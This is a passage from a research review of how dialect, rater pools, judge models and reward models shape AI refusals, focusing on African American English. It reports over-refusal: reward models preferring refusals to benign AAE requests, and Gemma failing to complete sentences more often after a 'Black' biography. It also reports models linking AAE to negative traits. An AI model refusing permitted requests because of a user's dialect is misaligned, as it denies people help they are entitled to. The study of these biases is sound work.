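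The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 chat models and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models scored toward the secular and self-expression ends of the two dimensions. To measure the overlap with people, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. That figure is imprecise because GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' own labels 80–91% of the time and the main analysis excluded every choice of the ordinary Llama answer. These limitations cast less doubt on the finding that the models skew toward secular and self-expression values.

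Preference datasets usually offer at most four responses, which developers get by sampling from a model repeatedly. On average, 15% of sets of four contained at least one traditional answer and 30% contained at least one survival answer. Making the sampling more random did not reliably raise these figures, but they rose to 60% and 53% when the researchers asked a model to write four responses together that represented "diverse values".

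A training experiment by Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of the responses from the effect of the rater. Using PRISM's prompts, they had GPT-4o play a rater with a fixed preference, such as always wanting the more traditional answer, and trained Llama models on its choices. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original models. The trained models barely beat chance when the rater had chosen between ordinary sampled responses, even from 21 different models, but won around 70–90% of the time when it had chosen between the deliberately varied responses from a single model. Since the rater's preference was the same throughout, the difference came from the responses it could choose between. GPT-4o both picked the training answers and graded the results, which makes the test somewhat circular, but this was equally true in every condition.

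These experiments concerned values, not dialect or refusal, but the same reasoning applies. If every candidate version of the city hall post drops the swearing, a rater who wants it kept cannot express that preference. If every candidate for the translation request complies, no rater can reject a refusal, and the reward model learns nothing about refusing such messages. Hiring more AAE speakers as raters would not change either case.

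The team used the varied responses to build a public dataset, Community Alignment. Its raters are separate from the 15,000 people surveyed.

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Not in English | Choices traceable to individual raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 115 | 169,352 | 0% | No |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% | Yes |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% | Yes |

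Zhang and colleagues had at least ten people judge the same responses for 2,582 of the prompts in their dataset, which lets researchers see disagreement that a single label would hide. They also balanced a subset of 2,215 raters on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on dialect. The dataset's variety in language comes from French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, not from varieties of English.

### How much African American English the data contains

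In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open collections of mostly English pretraining text for AAE. A classifier labelled 0.007% of the documents in RedPajama as AAE, 0.07% in C4 (a widely used set of web pages) and 0.18% in RedPajama-v2. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational text, had 0.0009%, or fewer than one document in 100,000. The 0.18% figure is the least certain because it comes from a sample, with a margin of 0.09 percentage points either way, and the document counts printed beside it work out closer to 0.4%.

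If African American English (AAE) made up 0.007% to 0.18% of a preference dataset the size of Helpful and Harmless, the dataset would contain between 12 and 305 comparisons in the dialect. At the lower end, a few unusual judgments could determine what a reward model learns about AAE.

Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor built the classifier in 2016 from tweets tagged with a location. They matched each location with census figures on the neighbourhood's racial make-up and trained the model to link language to population. For a new text, it estimates the shares of African American, White, Hispanic and other language, which add up to 1. The African American share therefore measures how closely a text resembles tweets from Black neighbourhoods, which is related to its use of AAE grammar but not the same thing.

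The classifier produces many false positives. Deas and colleagues had three AAE speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics read a sample of the texts it had flagged in C4. The readers found features of AAE in 44.7% of texts with an African American share of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those above 0.9, so the classifier was least reliable at its highest scores. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms or the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. Weighted by the size of each band, the rate for all texts at 0.5 or higher is about 42%. If that rate held for everything the classifier flagged in C4, the true share of AAE would be nearer 0.03% than 0.07%.

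The classifier also misses real AAE. When Mire and colleagues ran it on AAE that people had written or spoken, mostly tweets, the average African American share was only 0.39, against 0.34 for White, so it must have classified many of those texts as something other than AAE. Two sentences of dialect in a long web page would be even harder to detect. Even so, C4 would need about 14 times as many AAE documents as the classifier found for the dialect to reach 1%.

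Much of the AAE in C4 is also a poor guide to how people speak. About 12% of the documents shared long strings of words with rap lyrics. The readers judged 51% of the texts with AAE features unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from company accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. The readers thought about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, although they agreed with one another on this no more than chance would predict. A model whose AAE training text came mainly from such sources might well associate the dialect with profanity or posturing before any rater was involved, as the pretraining explanation requires. Deas and colleagues did not test this by training a model on the text.

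Cleaning the data also removes dialect. C4's developers dropped every page containing a word from a block list. The list removed about 8% of all pages but 37% of those that the classifier had labelled AAE, based on the counts in *Data Caricatures*. Some of the removed pages were offensive ones that the developers meant to drop. More recent filters use models instead of word lists, but 13 of the 16 that Deas and colleagues tested were still more likely to discard AAE than SAE.

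Nobody has published a comparable count of documents for preference data. Mire and colleagues instead sampled up to 30,000 texts from each public dataset behind their reward models and averaged the classifier's African American share, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.08 across datasets. Ordinary SAE also gets a score, so these averages are not the percentage of texts in AAE. For example, responses in a standard benchmark averaged 0.06 and its prompts 0.12. If SAE text scores 0.06 and natural AAE 0.39, an average of 0.08 could mean that about 6% of a dataset is AAE. It could equally mean that the dataset has no AAE and slightly more informal prompts. The averages are consistent with AAE being scarce in preference data, but they don't show how scarce it is.

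### When a model supplies the preferences

Developers can also ask a language model which response is better. UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset, consists of judgments by GPT-4, and at least six of the reward models in Mire and colleagues' study were trained on some version of it. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write principles and a model picks the response that fits them better. Its picks serve as preference data.

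When a model replaces human raters, the preferences depend on that model and the wording of its instructions instead of on who the raters were. A single judge can also turn a slight preference into a unanimous one. In the worked example, the pool with 90% outsiders preferred the refusal 55% of the time, giving a reward gap of 0.20. A model that leaned the same way and always reported its more likely choice would pick the refusal every time. The reward gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of judgments favoring the refusal. It grows without limit as p approaches 100%, so training would keep widening the gap until some other part of the process stopped it. Recording the judge's probabilities instead of its final choices would avoid this, but the judge would still lean toward the refusal.

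The source of this leaning is less clear. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit values from their base models, so models used as judges likely do too. The 21 models in the Meta study leaned the same way in what they wrote, but a model that writes secular answers by default won't necessarily choose them as a judge. When the researchers in that study told GPT-4o to pick the more traditional of two answers, its choices matched their labels on the traditional–secular dimension 85.8% of the time. Explicit instructions can evidently override much of a judge's default preference.

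The instructions therefore matter a lot. Kirk and colleagues asked each PRISM participant to write principles for an AI system, and professionalism and harmlessness were among the most common themes. A judging model told to "be professional" could mark down a reply in AAE, or prefer the polite letter to the angry post, even if the people who wrote the principle intended neither. Participants' stated values were also only weakly related to the qualities they credited in the answers they rated highest.

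One practical advantage of written principles is that a developer can add a sentence saying that dialect and profanity are not harms in themselves, rerun the same comparisons and see which choices change. With human raters, the same experiment requires paying people to judge every comparison again.

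## Experiments on how different raters judge the same text

The make-up of a rater pool would hardly matter if community members and outsiders judged dialect messages alike. Researchers have tested this by giving the same text to different people, or by giving similar people different information about the text. Nearly all of them collected labels such as "offensive" or "unsafe" for a single text rather than choices between two responses, so applying their results to preference data requires extra assumptions.

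### Telling raters about the dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, took two collections of tweets widely used to train hate speech filters and scored each tweet with the 2016 dialect classifier by Blodgett, Green and O'Connor. In a collection of about 25,000 tweets, the AAE score correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive", where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the other, of about 100,000 tweets, the correlation with "abusive" was 0.35. The first collection also had a separate label for hate speech, which was almost unrelated to the AAE score (−0.06), as its raters had marked AAE tweets as offensive far more than as hateful.

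A filter trained on the first collection flagged 46% of AAE tweets that raters had not labelled offensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in White-aligned English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found that all five erred in the same direction.

These correlations don't prove that raters misjudged the dialect. The smaller collection came from a Twitter search for terms in a hate speech database, and raters labelled 77% of the results offensive. Such a search finds AAE tweets mainly when they contain a listed word, such as a reclaimed slur, so dialect and offensive vocabulary could be correlated in the data before any rater reads it.

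An experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by keeping the tweets fixed. Sap and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each condition and five ratings per tweet in each. Some workers saw only the tweet. Others also saw its estimated dialect and were told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third group was encouraged to consider the author's likely race. All the workers said whether the tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone.

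| Information given with AAE tweets | Offends me: yes | Could offend anyone: yes | Could offend anyone: maybe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 42.5% | 25.1% |
| Dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% | 22.7% |
| Author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% | 28.4% |

Raters who knew the dialect or likely race were 9 to 12 percentage points less likely to say that a text "could offend anyone". Only those who knew the likely race were significantly less likely to be offended themselves. The experiment shows that some "offensive" labels depended on missing context, but not that the lower figures are correct. About three quarters of the raters were White, and Sap and colleagues note that a wish not to seem prejudiced could have influenced the answers.

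The wording of the question affected the ratings more than either kind of information did. With no added context, the share of "yes" ratings was 15.6 percentage points higher when the question was about anyone than when it was about the rater. A developer who asks raters to consider how a hypothetical reader might react may therefore collect many more "yes" ratings than one who asks for their own reactions.

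### Dialect, swearing and racism

In African American English (AAE), "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". A rater who flags the sentence might be reacting to the dialect or to the word "ass", and a single label can't show which. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these reactions. They chose five AAE posts without swearing, five posts with swearing but no AAE, and five anti-Black posts with neither. They had 641 Americans rate how offensive and how racist each post was, then answer questions about their politics and beliefs.

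| Rater's attitude | AAE posts rated racist | Swearing posts rated offensive | Anti-Black posts rated racist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | +0.09 | not significant | −0.57 |
| Conservative politics | +0.08 (borderline) | +0.17 | −0.44 |
| Traditional values | not significant | +0.25 | −0.24 |
| Belief in one "correct" English | not significant | +0.11 | −0.17 |

Squaring the correlations in the table shows that racist beliefs account for about 33% of the variation in raters' average racism scores for the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the AAE posts. No attitude significantly predicted how offensive people found the AAE posts, and Black and White raters did not differ significantly on them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, correctly repeats the finding that people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic, but the effect was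 tiny in this experiment, and the much larger risk was that such raters would miss real racism.

People who believed in one correct English objected more than others to swearing, but not to AAE. This is some evidence against the idea that outsiders hear unfamiliar grammar as rude, as raters do in the worked example. But five posts are a very small sample of a dialect, and the researchers recorded raters' race, which is only a rough guide to who speaks AAE.

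Raters' politics had a clearer effect when dialect and swearing could appear together. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, including 270 in AAE, some of which also contained swear words or slurs. Two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black raters judged each post. More conservative raters found the AAE posts more offensive and more racist. Their racism ratings were especially high for AAE posts containing a reclaimed form of the N-word, with a coefficient of 0.47 compared with 0.21 for AAE posts generally. The two studies used different posts and statistical models, so vocabulary may not be the only reason their results differ.

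Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with scores from Perspective API. For AAE posts, the scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who believed in one correct English than with other people's, by 0.14. The difference in correlation between White and Black raters was smaller, at 0.08, and not significant. The researchers describe this comparison as a pilot study, and it can't show how Perspective's scores came to match one group's ratings more closely than another's.

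More recent work also finds that the words in a text matter more than who reads it. *Who and What?* (2026) analysed two rating datasets and found that no rater trait was a reliable predictor on its own. In one of them, 11 of the 15 reliable effects concerned the text, including ethnic slurs and vulgar expressions. But age and ideology mattered in combination. Among strong conservatives, older people gave lower offensiveness ratings than younger people, while among strong liberals they gave higher ones.

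### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

Tweets are very different from the material that preference raters see. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) came closer by collecting safety judgments of chatbot replies. The conversations came from people who had deliberately tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with about 60 to 70 raters per conversation. A separate group of 123 Americans, recruited for balance across race and age, judged another 350. Each rater saw the whole conversation but assessed only the chatbot's last reply.

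A reply counted as unsafe if a rater answered "yes" to any one of 16 or 24 detailed questions. One question asked about political affiliation, which the instructions explained as engaging in or downplaying a controversial topic, so a chatbot's shortened version of the city hall post could count as unsafe even if the rater saw nothing harmful in it. Regardless of who the raters were, a developer who trained on the combined label would teach the model to avoid politics.

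Trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. The experts chose "unsafe" when the crowd chose "safe" in 30% of cases, and the reverse in only 4%. Using experts would therefore have made these labels considerably more cautious. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the experts noticed risks that ordinary raters missed or applied a stricter policy to the same replies.

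*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed the combined data from 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. It opens with a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user returns. Among Black raters, 70% called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters.

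Even in this striking example, most of the variation is within the groups. With 23 Black and 25 White raters, those percentages mean that race accounts for about 11% of the variation in whether someone chose "unsafe". Nearly a third of the Black raters did not choose it, and more than a third of the White raters did. A developer who added one Black rater to a small panel could therefore easily miss the majority view among Black raters.

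Homan and colleagues analyzed ratings across all the conversations with a statistical model that accounts for some raters being stricter and some conversations being worse. Neither race nor gender alone had a clear large effect, but some combinations did. At the model's baseline, the odds that an East Asian woman would give a less safe rating were about half those of a White man. South Asian women tended to give less safe ratings than White men, but the estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no effect.

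In the model's estimates, Indigenous raters also appeared to react more strongly to severe content. Their estimated chance of choosing "unsafe" rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, while White raters' chance rose by only 11 points. Only ten raters identified as Indigenous, so a few individuals could strongly influence this result. Younger raters chose "unsafe" more often according to the discussion, but less often according to one passage in the results.

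These models can't isolate the effect of country because they have no separate term for whether a rater lived in India or the United States. Many of the South Asian raters probably lived in India, so a difference in their ratings could reflect ethnicity, local norms, or both.

Individual strictness mattered at least as much as most of these traits. When two raters had the same recorded demographics but one was a standard deviation stricter, they differed by a factor of about 2.2 on the paper's odds scale, slightly more than the gap between East Asian women and White men. Adding demographics and their combinations to the model reduced the variance between raters by less than a tenth. By another statistic in the paper, demographics and the phase of data collection together account for about 30% of the variation in ratings, so the exact share due to demographics is unclear. Either way, a developer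 could not predict a rater's judgments well from demographics alone.

### Raters from the group under discussion

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, tested one remedy for the concern about outsiders, which is to ask people to rate text about their own community. They had a contractor recruit three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35. People in one pool identified as African American, those in another as LGBTQ, and those in the control pool as neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites, for 382,500 ratings.

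The African American and control pools did not differ significantly in how often they called comments toxic. The control pool's odds of doing so were 0.986 times those of the African American pool, a difference within the margin of error. The African American pool was a little less likely to see insults and a little more likely to see identity attacks and profanity. Its odds of marking a comment as a threat were 40% higher than the control pool's. Replacing the control pool with African American raters would not simply have produced more lenient labels.

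Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the average. For 12.4% of comments, the two pools' mean toxicity ratings differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. About 71% of those comments mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools agreed. One comment complained that people would call a man who shot two police officers "mentally ill" rather than a terrorist because he was white. All five control raters found it toxic, and none of the African American raters did. The verdicts were reversed for a comment pointing out that a killer was black and his victims white.

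The first of those comments is the kind of angry political remark that a filter might wrongly remove, and a filter trained on the control pool's ratings would learn to do so. But Goyal and colleagues picked their examples from the 100 comments with the largest differences, and the news comments were mostly speech about African Americans, not speech in AAE. The contractor also selected the raters who scored highest on a 50-question toxicity test. The researchers kept ambiguous questions about the two communities out of the test, but screening for agreement could still have made the pools more alike.

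Evidence on protest is more limited. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier, relatively small study by Larimore and others, in which White and non-White people rated tweets differently, especially on topics such as police brutality and antiracist politics. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), Republicans, Democrats and independents labelled comments on LGBTQ+ news as positive or negative towards that community. Democrats and independents agreed with each other more than either group agreed with Republicans. Agreement between LGBTQ+ and other raters fell between those levels, with a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Party affiliation can evidently matter at least as much as belonging to the group under discussion. However, deciding whether a comment supports a community is a different task from deciding whether an angry post is harmful.

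### Noise or a real difference of view

Some disagreement is error. Raters get tired, misread sarcasm or click the wrong box. With only a few people in each pool, chance can also produce what looks like a cultural divide. If every rater had a 50% chance of calling a particular comment toxic, two pools of five would take unanimous and opposite positions on an average of one in 512 such comments. Among 2,000 such comments, there would be about four of these splits, even if the pools had identical views.

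*Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) tests whether rater demographics help explain polarised ratings of comments, meaning ratings that cluster around two separate values instead of one. If gender explains the split, separating men from women should reduce polarisation more than dividing the same raters at random into groups of the same sizes. Across four datasets, including both parts of DICES and ratings from *Annotators with Attitudes*, race and gender consistently explained some of the polarisation.

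Their analysis also helps explain the result from the African American pool. If men find one comment toxic and women find another toxic, combining the two comments can make the groups look the same. Two pools can therefore differ little on average and still disagree about individual comments. Some comments with only five or six ratings stayed polarised however Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos grouped the raters. They suggest that such a small sample may have missed a relevant group, and estimate that up to 20 raters per comment are enough for a reliable analysis, compared with the three to five in typical datasets.

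Excluding raters who seem careless can also remove minority opinions. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of the 123 American raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues list unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as another warning sign, though they checked each suspicious rater by hand before excluding anyone. Careless raters often disagree with the majority, but the only AAE speaker in a pool might too. Asking people to rate some texts twice would help tell them apart, because someone with a settled minority view should give the same answer again, while a careless rater often won't.

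Aroyo and colleagues argue that researchers should not by default treat differences between groups as bias to remove. On contested speech, the share of people who object is useful information, which a majority vote discards. A developer who keeps the individual ratings can also see whether the objections come mainly from one group. The 1,095-person study by Ali and colleagues suggests that keeping individual ratings also affects the trained model.

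This is a good argument for keeping the ratings, but it doesn't determine what a model should do with them. A chat model asked to shorten the city hall post must still either help or decline. Some disagreements remain even among people who know the dialect well. The AAE-speaking readers in *Data Caricatures* agreed substantially on whether a text was in the dialect, with a kappa of 0.75 after Deas and colleagues reduced the ratings to yes or no. Their kappa was only 0.19 on whether the text was appropriate.

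Members of a community can also misjudge harm, as can experts judging on its behalf. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that people can be biased against their own group. They also trained a toxicity filter on each pool's ratings. The filter trained on African American raters' judgments handled harmless comments containing "Muslim" better than the control filter did, but did worse on those containing "gay" and "queer". Goyal and colleagues also describe tests by Davidson and colleagues in which a classifier trained on expert annotators' labels flagged tweets in Black-aligned language as sexist nearly twice as often as those in White-aligned language.

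Community raters know things that outsiders may not, such as whether a phrase is a joke, a threat or an ordinary way of saying "him". Their view deserves most weight on such questions of meaning. Knowing the dialect helps less in deciding whether a rude post that everyone understands should stay up, because that is a question about values.

### From a toxicity label to a preference

None of these rating studies collected preferences between responses. The two Sap studies and Goyal and colleagues collected ratings of posts and comments, while DICES contains safety ratings of single chatbot replies. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) did similar work with AI-generated images and reports that differences between groups depended on the context. PRISM and Community Alignment do contain preferences, but neither recorded raters' dialect.

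Inferring refusals from toxicity labels requires assuming that people who find a user's message offensive will also prefer a response that declines to help with it. They may not, since PRISM's participants gave refusals lower scores. A DICES rating is closer to a preference because it concerns a reply, but it doesn't show which of two "safe" replies the rater would choose.

The 2019 priming experiment shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose raters who said an AAE tweet could offend someone always chose a refusal, those who said "no" always chose a helpful answer, and those who said "maybe" split evenly. The refusal would then win 55% of comparisons when raters saw only the tweet and 44% when they knew the dialect. With the settings of the earlier worked example, training on the first group's choices would raise the refusal rate from 5% to about 28%, while training on the second group's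 would cut it to about 0.5%.

If raters instead followed their own sense of offence, the refusal would win only 33% of comparisons even without the dialect information, and refusals would almost disappear. The same workers rating the same tweets could thus produce either an overcautious model or a helpful one, depending on how their reactions determined their choices. To test this directly, researchers could ask AAE speakers and outsiders to label each message and choose between a refusal and a helpful answer.

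Such a test would also need to vary the dialect of the answer, because raters who accept AAE from a user could still rate a chatbot lower for writing it, even if the user had asked for it. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), however, Black American raters mostly disagreed that AAE texts would be offensive coming from a chatbot.

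## Tests that give models the same message in two dialects or political directions

Researchers can also test a trained model directly instead of studying the raters. In a paired-text test, they give the model two texts with the same meaning, one in SAE and one in AAE, and compare the outputs. Any difference should come from the wording, not the topic. The political version uses a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, which can't have the same meaning but can match in length and style.

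Most of these tests examine reward models, so the step from a reward to a refusal still needs an argument.

### Seventeen reward models on a rewritten benchmark

Mire and colleagues started from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. Each item contains a prompt and two responses, one labeled "chosen" because people preferred it or because a stronger model wrote it. A reward model gets the item right if it scores the chosen response higher. The researchers dropped items containing computer code, which a change of dialect would break, and kept 1,843.

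The researchers then converted every prompt and response into AAE with two sets of ten rules. The first set changes grammar, for example by dropping "is" or by turning "cannot provide you with information" into "cannot provide you with no information". The second changes spelling to suggest pronunciation.

All 17 reward models were less accurate on the AAE version. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. Two models fell 7 points, from 82% and 80%. On a benchmark of this size, a 4-point drop means about 74 more wrong choices.

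Some wrong choices favoured over-refusal. When the prompt asked how to "kill the lights in my room", one reward model scored working instructions higher in SAE, but in AAE it scored a refusal to help with "killing lights" higher. Another rated a flat refusal above a definition of identity theft. In the opposite direction, one model gave its higher score to a reply that helped to plan a killing, and another to a sexist poem. Mire and colleagues give these as examples and do not count the errors in each direction, so the 4 points do not measure over-refusal.

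In the example of the sick dog, the question about where to have the dog put down was identical in both versions, and the curt refusal, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", shows no trace of rewriting. Only the longer, sympathetic answer changed, and it now included phrases such as "no infermation on ha to ufenize your dog". That answer also declines to say where the owner could go, so the reward model switched its preference from a gentle refusal to a blunt one after the rewriting rules had damaged the gentle one.

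The leaked PIN example has the same imbalance. The conversion rules rewrote a long, polite refusal but left the competing reply, "1234", unchanged. This imbalance could produce errors in both directions, because the rules barely alter short replies but add odd spellings to long ones, which then lose reward. It can't explain every error, since the rules visibly rewrote both replies about the lights. But some of the lost accuracy may reflect the quality of the conversion rather than the dialect.

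### Different results on dialect that people wrote

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of each benchmark response and its AAE version. All 17 models scored the AAE version lower. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, a difference in standard deviations) ranged from 0.44 to 1.03, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large.

The pattern did not hold for AAE that people had written or spoken. This second collection pairs 2,365 such texts, mostly tweets, with human translations into SAE. Six reward models scored the SAE versions higher, nine scored the AAE versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. The largest effect size was 0.34 in favor of SAE and 0.65 in favor of AAE.

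The two collections also differ in which dialect is the original. The benchmark converts SAE texts into AAE, while the tweets were written in AAE and converted into SAE. If conversion in either direction makes a text slightly less natural, the benchmark puts AAE at a disadvantage and the tweet collection does the same to SAE. The tweets are also casual and have no prompts, so the researchers had to present each one as a reply to an empty message. They acknowledge that the effect of this on the scores is unknown.

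They also correlated each reward model's scores with how closely texts resembled AAE, as measured by the 2016 dialect classifier. A negative correlation means that texts closer to AAE tended to receive lower scores. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the table's caption and the paper's conclusions use this reading.) On the benchmark, the correlation was negative for 11 models, positive for five and about zero for one. On the human-written texts, it was negative for nine and positive for eight, and the strongest values, −0.32 and +0.38, correspond to about 10% and 14% of the variation in scores. Unlike the paired comparison, this analysis doesn't hold meaning constant, so the scores might reflect what AAE-like texts tend to be about.

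When Mire and colleagues varied the dialect of replies to AAE prompts, all 17 models scored SAE replies higher than AAE replies, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. In 13 of them, the preference was slightly weaker than after SAE prompts, so the user's dialect had some influence. A chat model trained on these scores would learn to answer AAE prompts in SAE.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a similar default in ordinary language models. For all six models tested, a continuation in Standard American English (SAE) was more predictable than one in African American English (AAE), even after a passage in AAE. The models differed more when asked to pick a continuation. After an AAE passage, Phi-4 picked SAE 59.9% of the time, while Gemma 3 picked AAE 63.4% of the time.

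Replying in SAE is not over-refusal, and it may not be a mistake. Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and others in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used SAE. But if a user asks for help with a text that should stay in AAE, the same reward would push the model to change it to SAE.

### Ten newer reward models

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) avoided the problem of damaged responses by keeping the response unchanged. It used 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, planning and programming, each written in both dialects and followed by the same correct answer. Ten newer reward models from three providers scored every combination. A model that scored only the content would give both versions the same score on average.

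Eight of the ten models gave different scores depending on the dialect, five scoring higher when the problem was in SAE and three when it was in AAE. The direction also varied by task. Across all ten models, scores were higher in SAE for programming problems and higher in AAE for logic and planning problems, with no significant gap for mathematics. These task effects were small, at most 0.25 standard deviations.

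| Test | Reward models scoring SAE higher | Reward models scoring AAE higher | No significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues, benchmark responses converted by rule | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Mire and colleagues, tweets and speech with human translations | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Elle, reasoning problems with identical answers | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Elle's result is also less relevant to refusals than it seems. A chat model learns from differences between the rewards for several responses to the same prompt. If a reward model subtracts half a point from every response to an AAE question, the refusal and the helpful answer lose the same amount, so the deduction cancels out in the equation for the trained model's behaviour. A penalty on the question matters only if it is larger for some responses than for others. The accuracy test by Mire and colleagues compares two responses to one prompt, so it is more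 relevant here despite its awkward conversions.

Elle then tested word fragments in isolation by having the reward models score each one as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Some fragments, such as "wanna" and "lil", occurred only in the dialect texts, and others, such as "Calculate" and "regardless", only in the SAE texts. The fragments found only in AAE scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on average, and the pooled result for five dialects was similar. This is evidence against the idea that reward models simply penalize dialect words in every context. It is only weak evidence that they favor the dialect, because "Calculate" is a poor answer to that question in any variety of English.

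Another explanation for all these shifts in preference is that reward models respond to writing style in general. As noted earlier, they score text higher when it is in the style of their own base model, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds this bias so entangled with content that a simple correction can't remove it. A text converted into AAE moves away from that style, as does one with typing errors or one written by a novelist.

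### Gaps that appear before preference training

Base models have had only pretraining, yet they also show a dialect gap, which suggests that preference training did not cause it. Elle measured how well nine base models predicted the reasoning problems in each dialect, and all nine predicted the AAE versions less well. The average difference was 0.56 nats per token, which means that the probability the models gave the actual next token was about 1.75 times as high in SAE as in AAE (as a geometric average).

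Elle also calculated how training on each problem would change a base model. On a scale where 1 means that two problems push the model in identical directions, the SAE and AAE versions of a problem scored 0.35, while two unrelated SAE problems scored 0.57. Deleting 15% of the characters from an SAE problem had nearly the same effect as changing its dialect, with a score of 0.36. The unrelated problems came from one benchmark with a common format, which probably made the changes they caused more alike than those from two random web pages. Even so, a model that treated dialect as a surface detail would not produce these scores.

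Later training does not remove the disadvantage. GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the problems in SAE and 88.0% in AAE when it reasoned step by step, and all the other chat models that Elle tested also did worse in AAE. A simple classifier could identify a problem's dialect at least 99% of the time from the internal states of nine smaller chat models, so these models have the information needed to treat the dialects differently. Elle did not train any models, so the study can't establish which part of training created the gap, but the base models' results show that some of it exists before preference training.

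A gap of this kind could carry over from a language model to a reward model built on it. Christian and colleagues found that values carry over in this way. They had ten leading reward models score every item in their vocabularies as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", than those built on Meta's Llama, which gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. The original Gemma and Llama models differed in the same way before any reward training.

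To rule out differences in the preference data, Christian and colleagues trained their own Gemma and Llama reward models on identical comparisons. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed, and then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring them close together. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many, and two existing reward models trained by another method on more than 630,000 comparisons remained far apart.

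None of this concerned dialect, but it makes it plausible that a base model's associations with AAE would also persist, especially since preference data contains so little AAE to correct them. However, Elle's results suggest that dialect preferences may be less stable than values. Among reward models from the institute Ai2, one built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored SAE problems higher, while one built on the instruction-tuned version scored AAE problems higher. If the preference had been fixed in pretraining, both would have favored the same dialect.

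An older study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), compared a model family before and after the developer added human feedback. It showed language models a text in AAE or SAE and measured how strongly they associated different adjectives with the writer. The prompts didn't mention race, but the models linked AAE with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid". In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models chose conviction 68.7% of the time for AAE and 62.1% for SAE.

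Unlike GPT-3, GPT-3.5 was trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives the models gave when asked openly about African Americans improved from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. The adjectives they linked to African American English (AAE) went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change within chance variation. The gap between open and hidden attitudes therefore grew from about 1.4 points to 2.1, but only because the open attitudes improved.

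Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 is close to the before-and-after test that could separate the effects of preference training from those of pretraining. On this measure, human feedback neither created the dialect prejudice nor removed it. However, the two models also differed in other parts of their training, and both are long out of date. The comparison also concerns judgments about a writer, which may not affect whether a model will carry out a task such as translating that writer's sentence.

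### A test that counted refusals

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Irti Haq and Belén Saldías tested chat models instead of reward models. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B to complete about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, each in one sentence. Each unfinished sentence stayed the same across conditions. In some conditions, a short biography, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", came before it. In others, the instruction was in AAE, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore), or plain English with no biography.

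Qwen never refused. Gemma's failure to complete the sentence depended heavily on the condition, with 2,201 prompts in each.

| What came before the unfinished sentence | Explicit refusals | Other failures to complete it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography, "Black" | 7 | 630 | 28.9% |
| Biography, "White" | 15 | 440 | 20.7% |
| Biography, "Singaporean" | 6 | 408 | 18.8% |
| Instruction in AAE, no biography | 3 | 116 | 5.4% |
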